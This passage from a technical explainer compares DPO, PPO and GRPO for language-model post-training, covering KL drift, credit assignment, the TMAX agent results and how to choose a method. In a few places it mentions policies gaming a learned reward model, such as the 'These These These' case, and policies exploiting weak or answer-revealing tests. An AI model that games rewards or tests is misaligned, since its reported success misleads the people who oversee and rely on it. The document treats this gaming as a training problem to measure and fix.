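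*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that algorithm rankings reverse as models grow. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, a relative of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. The study also tested 20 variants of DPO in 100 runs, and none outperformed the original after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer with a weak DPO result should therefore probably try fresh samples before another variant of the loss, unless the logs show a specific problem with length.

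### Why online training tends to drift less

Online training can stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this by considering tasks that have many correct answers.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. It gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. If training keeps only the correct samples, the probabilities of A and B become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL from the starting model is then $\log 2.5$, or 0.92 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. A fixed dataset in which every answer is B would instead teach the model to give only B. That policy is also always correct, but its KL from the starting model is 2.30 nats.

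Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a correct-or-incorrect reward converges to the perfect policy with the lowest KL. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee the outcome of a real run.

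Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the model's performance on older benchmarks than SFT did.

On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested two methods to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from wrong answers. One trained only on the policy's own correct answers and behaved much like GRPO. The other, SimPO, learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers and behaved much like SFT. Fresh samples therefore mattered more than negative examples. However, SimPO has no reference model, and they did not run DPO, so the size of the effect for DPO is unknown.

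"RL's Razor" found that a model's KL divergence from its starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, the forward KL (averaged over the starting model's outputs) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the KL in PPO's objective explained 93%. The fit was looser in the language model experiments, at 71%. A model trained with SFT on an ideal dataset that minimised the KL forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Offline training can evidently stay close to the starting model if the training data are close to that model's outputs.

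The theorem doesn't justify dropping the KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. Unlike a correct-or-incorrect reward, which stops rising once every answer is correct, a learned reward can keep rising as the policy moves toward text that the reward model overrates. This is how Ziegler and colleagues' model came to write "These These These". In RLHF on human preferences, drift can still be harmful, although fresh samples make it easier to measure and penalise.

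### PPO's own trouble with long sequences

If long responses are a reason to avoid DPO, PPO has to do better on them, and its record is mixed. PPO usually receives a reward only at the end of a response, and its value model has to predict that reward from every earlier point. Most implementations combine these predictions with generalised advantage estimation. If rewards and predictions aren't discounted over time, the advantage of token $t$ is

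$$A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the predicted reward before token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward for that token, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the effect of a surprise fades for earlier tokens. Suppose a poor value model predicts 0.5 at every position and the response turns out to be correct, for a reward of 1. The only surprise is 0.5 at the last token. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common setting, a token 100 places earlier receives an advantage of 0.003 and one 1,000 places earlier receives about $10^{-23}$, so a decisive step early in a long solution would get almost no credit.

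Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives every token the full 0.5, including tokens in both useful and pointless steps. A good value model would solve this problem because its prediction would jump when the useful step appeared, but whether it can learn to do so depends on the task.

*RAGEN* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on agents that act over many turns. PPO scored higher and collapsed later on a simple choice between two options and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice, probably because the value of each position was hard to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, finds that PPO tends to be steadier when rewards are noisy and distant. GRPO is simpler and needs fewer updates, and the final rewards are often similar. These results don't support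 a general claim that value models fail on long tasks.

The probability ratios that PPO relies on to reuse old samples also add noise. When the policy has changed since it wrote a response, PPO weights each token by its new probability divided by its old one. Weighting the whole response would require multiplying these ratios together. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of their product over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 2, so a change of one standard deviation raises or lowers the response's weight by a factor of 7.4.

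PPO weights each token separately instead of multiplying the token ratios together, so each ratio stays close to 1. But this treats the earlier part of the response as if the current policy had written it, which becomes less accurate as the samples age. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the usual proof for per-token weights doesn't cover GRPO, which gives a whole response a single advantage. They therefore used only fresh batches for GRPO. DPO's loss has no such ratio to an older policy, so it's easier to train with DPO on responses that are a few dozen updates old.

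The program that generates text and the one that computes gradients can also assign different probabilities to the same token, as GLM-5's developers found. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduced this mismatch by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision when training agents to work in a computer terminal. They also used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores a token if the two probabilities differ too much, with a threshold of 0.1. The mismatch affects DPO much less, because offline DPO has no separate generator during training and online DPO never uses the generator's probabilities in its loss.

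TMAX shows that online training can work on long tasks but can also be fragile. Each attempt allowed up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens, and solving a task typically took 25 to 30 steps. The recipe raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. However, Ivison and colleagues report that runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. Larger groups of attempts per task and the more precise final layer both helped.

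A more reliable sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent runs its commands, sometimes let training run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. When a command fails because a server is overloaded, the algorithm treats the failure as the agent's mistake. Changing beta or switching between DPO and PPO would not fix that. TMAX also used a KL coefficient of zero and no value model, so its instability isn't direct evidence about ordinary PPO.

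### A procedure for choosing

Compute limits the options first. The table lists what each method needs during training.

| Method | Models in use | Writes responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, plus the reference model or its stored log-probabilities | No |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, and a reward model or checking program | Yes |
| GRPO | Policy, a reward model or checking program, and a reference model if it has a KL penalty | Yes |
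| PPO | The same as GRPO, plus a value model | Yes |

Generating responses can take most of the hardware. Ivison and colleagues used six machines to generate responses and two to train on them. Short chat answers take less hardware to generate. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs to generate them and 32 to train.

A developer can then choose in this order:

1. **Check the reward.** Without a way to score new responses, online training is impossible, and offline DPO is the practical choice. If a reward model exists, people should rate a few hundred pairs of the current policy's own responses to see whether the model agrees with them. Good accuracy on the original dataset isn't enough, because the policy will move away from it.
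2. **Check who wrote the data.** If another model wrote the preferred responses, fine-tune the starting model on them before DPO, or generate new pairs with the starting model. Offline DPO is most reliable when its responses resemble the policy's own.
3. **Try occasional fresh samples.** If the reward is reliable but compute is limited, generate new responses every 100 updates and keep DPO's loss. This captured most of the benefit of online training in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.
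4. **Decide how strict the KL budget is.** If only the released model has to stay below a limit, save DPO checkpoints, measure each one's KL and choose the best that qualifies. If the policy must stay near a limit throughout training, use PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty. An adaptive controller is reasonable here even though most recipes have dropped it. No penalty guarantees a maximum, so the developer still has to measure the result.
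5. **Consider length last.** Long responses with preference labels call for a length-corrected DPO loss before they call for PPO. Long tasks with a reliable final score favour online training. PPO's value model is worth its cost if its predictions at the midpoint of held-out attempts distinguish the successes from the failures. Otherwise, GRPO is simpler.

### Short chat preferences

Suppose a team has 60,000 human-labelled pairs of chat answers, mostly 100 to 500 tokens long, a single server with eight GPUs, and no reward model it trusts. Offline DPO is the sensible start, with a sweep over beta and the learning rate and regular KL measurements. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that switching to PPO might add about a point on average, while better preference data could add several.

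If the results level off, the team can train a reward model on the same pairs and test it on the policy's new answers. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that agrees with people 70% of the time on similar comparisons would be quite good. The team could then sample eight answers from the policy for each of 20,000 prompts, keep the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest, and run DPO again. At 300 tokens an answer, this would require generating 48 million tokens, which is far less work than running PPO from the start.

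A KL budget would change this choice only if it had to hold throughout training. If the limit were 10 nats and the best checkpoint was at 14, the team could use an earlier checkpoint or repeat the run with a larger beta. PPO would become attractive if several such runs exceeded the limit or lost too much quality in meeting it.

### Long agent trajectories

Online training with GRPO or PPO is the better choice for a coding agent that makes 30 tool calls over 40,000 tokens, if tests can check its finished work. The agent's actions determine what it sees next, so a fixed dataset quickly stops covering the situations that the new policy encounters.

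The tests deserve at least as much attention as the algorithm, because a KL penalty can make a policy slower to exploit a bad test but can't fix the test. When Ivison and colleagues used another model to check their 14,601 generated tasks, it rated 76.4% of the tests too weak to confirm a correct solution and found that another 10.9% of tasks revealed the answer. Training on the repaired and filtered tasks raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

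The starting model also has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 32 attempts contains no success 72% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from that group. At a 10% success rate, this happens 3% of the time. SFT on recorded attempts can get a weak model to that point, as it did for Qwen 3 8B in TMAX, where the recordings included unsuccessful attempts. But SFT lowered the scores of the stronger Qwen 3.5, so a team should measure its effect before using it.

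The team should save checkpoints often, track the mismatch between the generating and training programs, and record sandbox failures separately from the agent's errors. It should also state any KL budget per token. At 0.01 nats per token, 20,000 tokens written by the agent add up to 200 nats, which would be alarming for a short chat answer. The team must exclude text returned by tools from both this sum and the loss, because the policy didn't write it.

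If the team has only logs of past work and can't rerun the tasks, it can't train online. As with long solutions, DPO would get a clearer signal from comparing alternative actions at the same point in a log than from comparing whole trajectories, provided someone can judge which action was better without seeing how the rest of the task would have gone.
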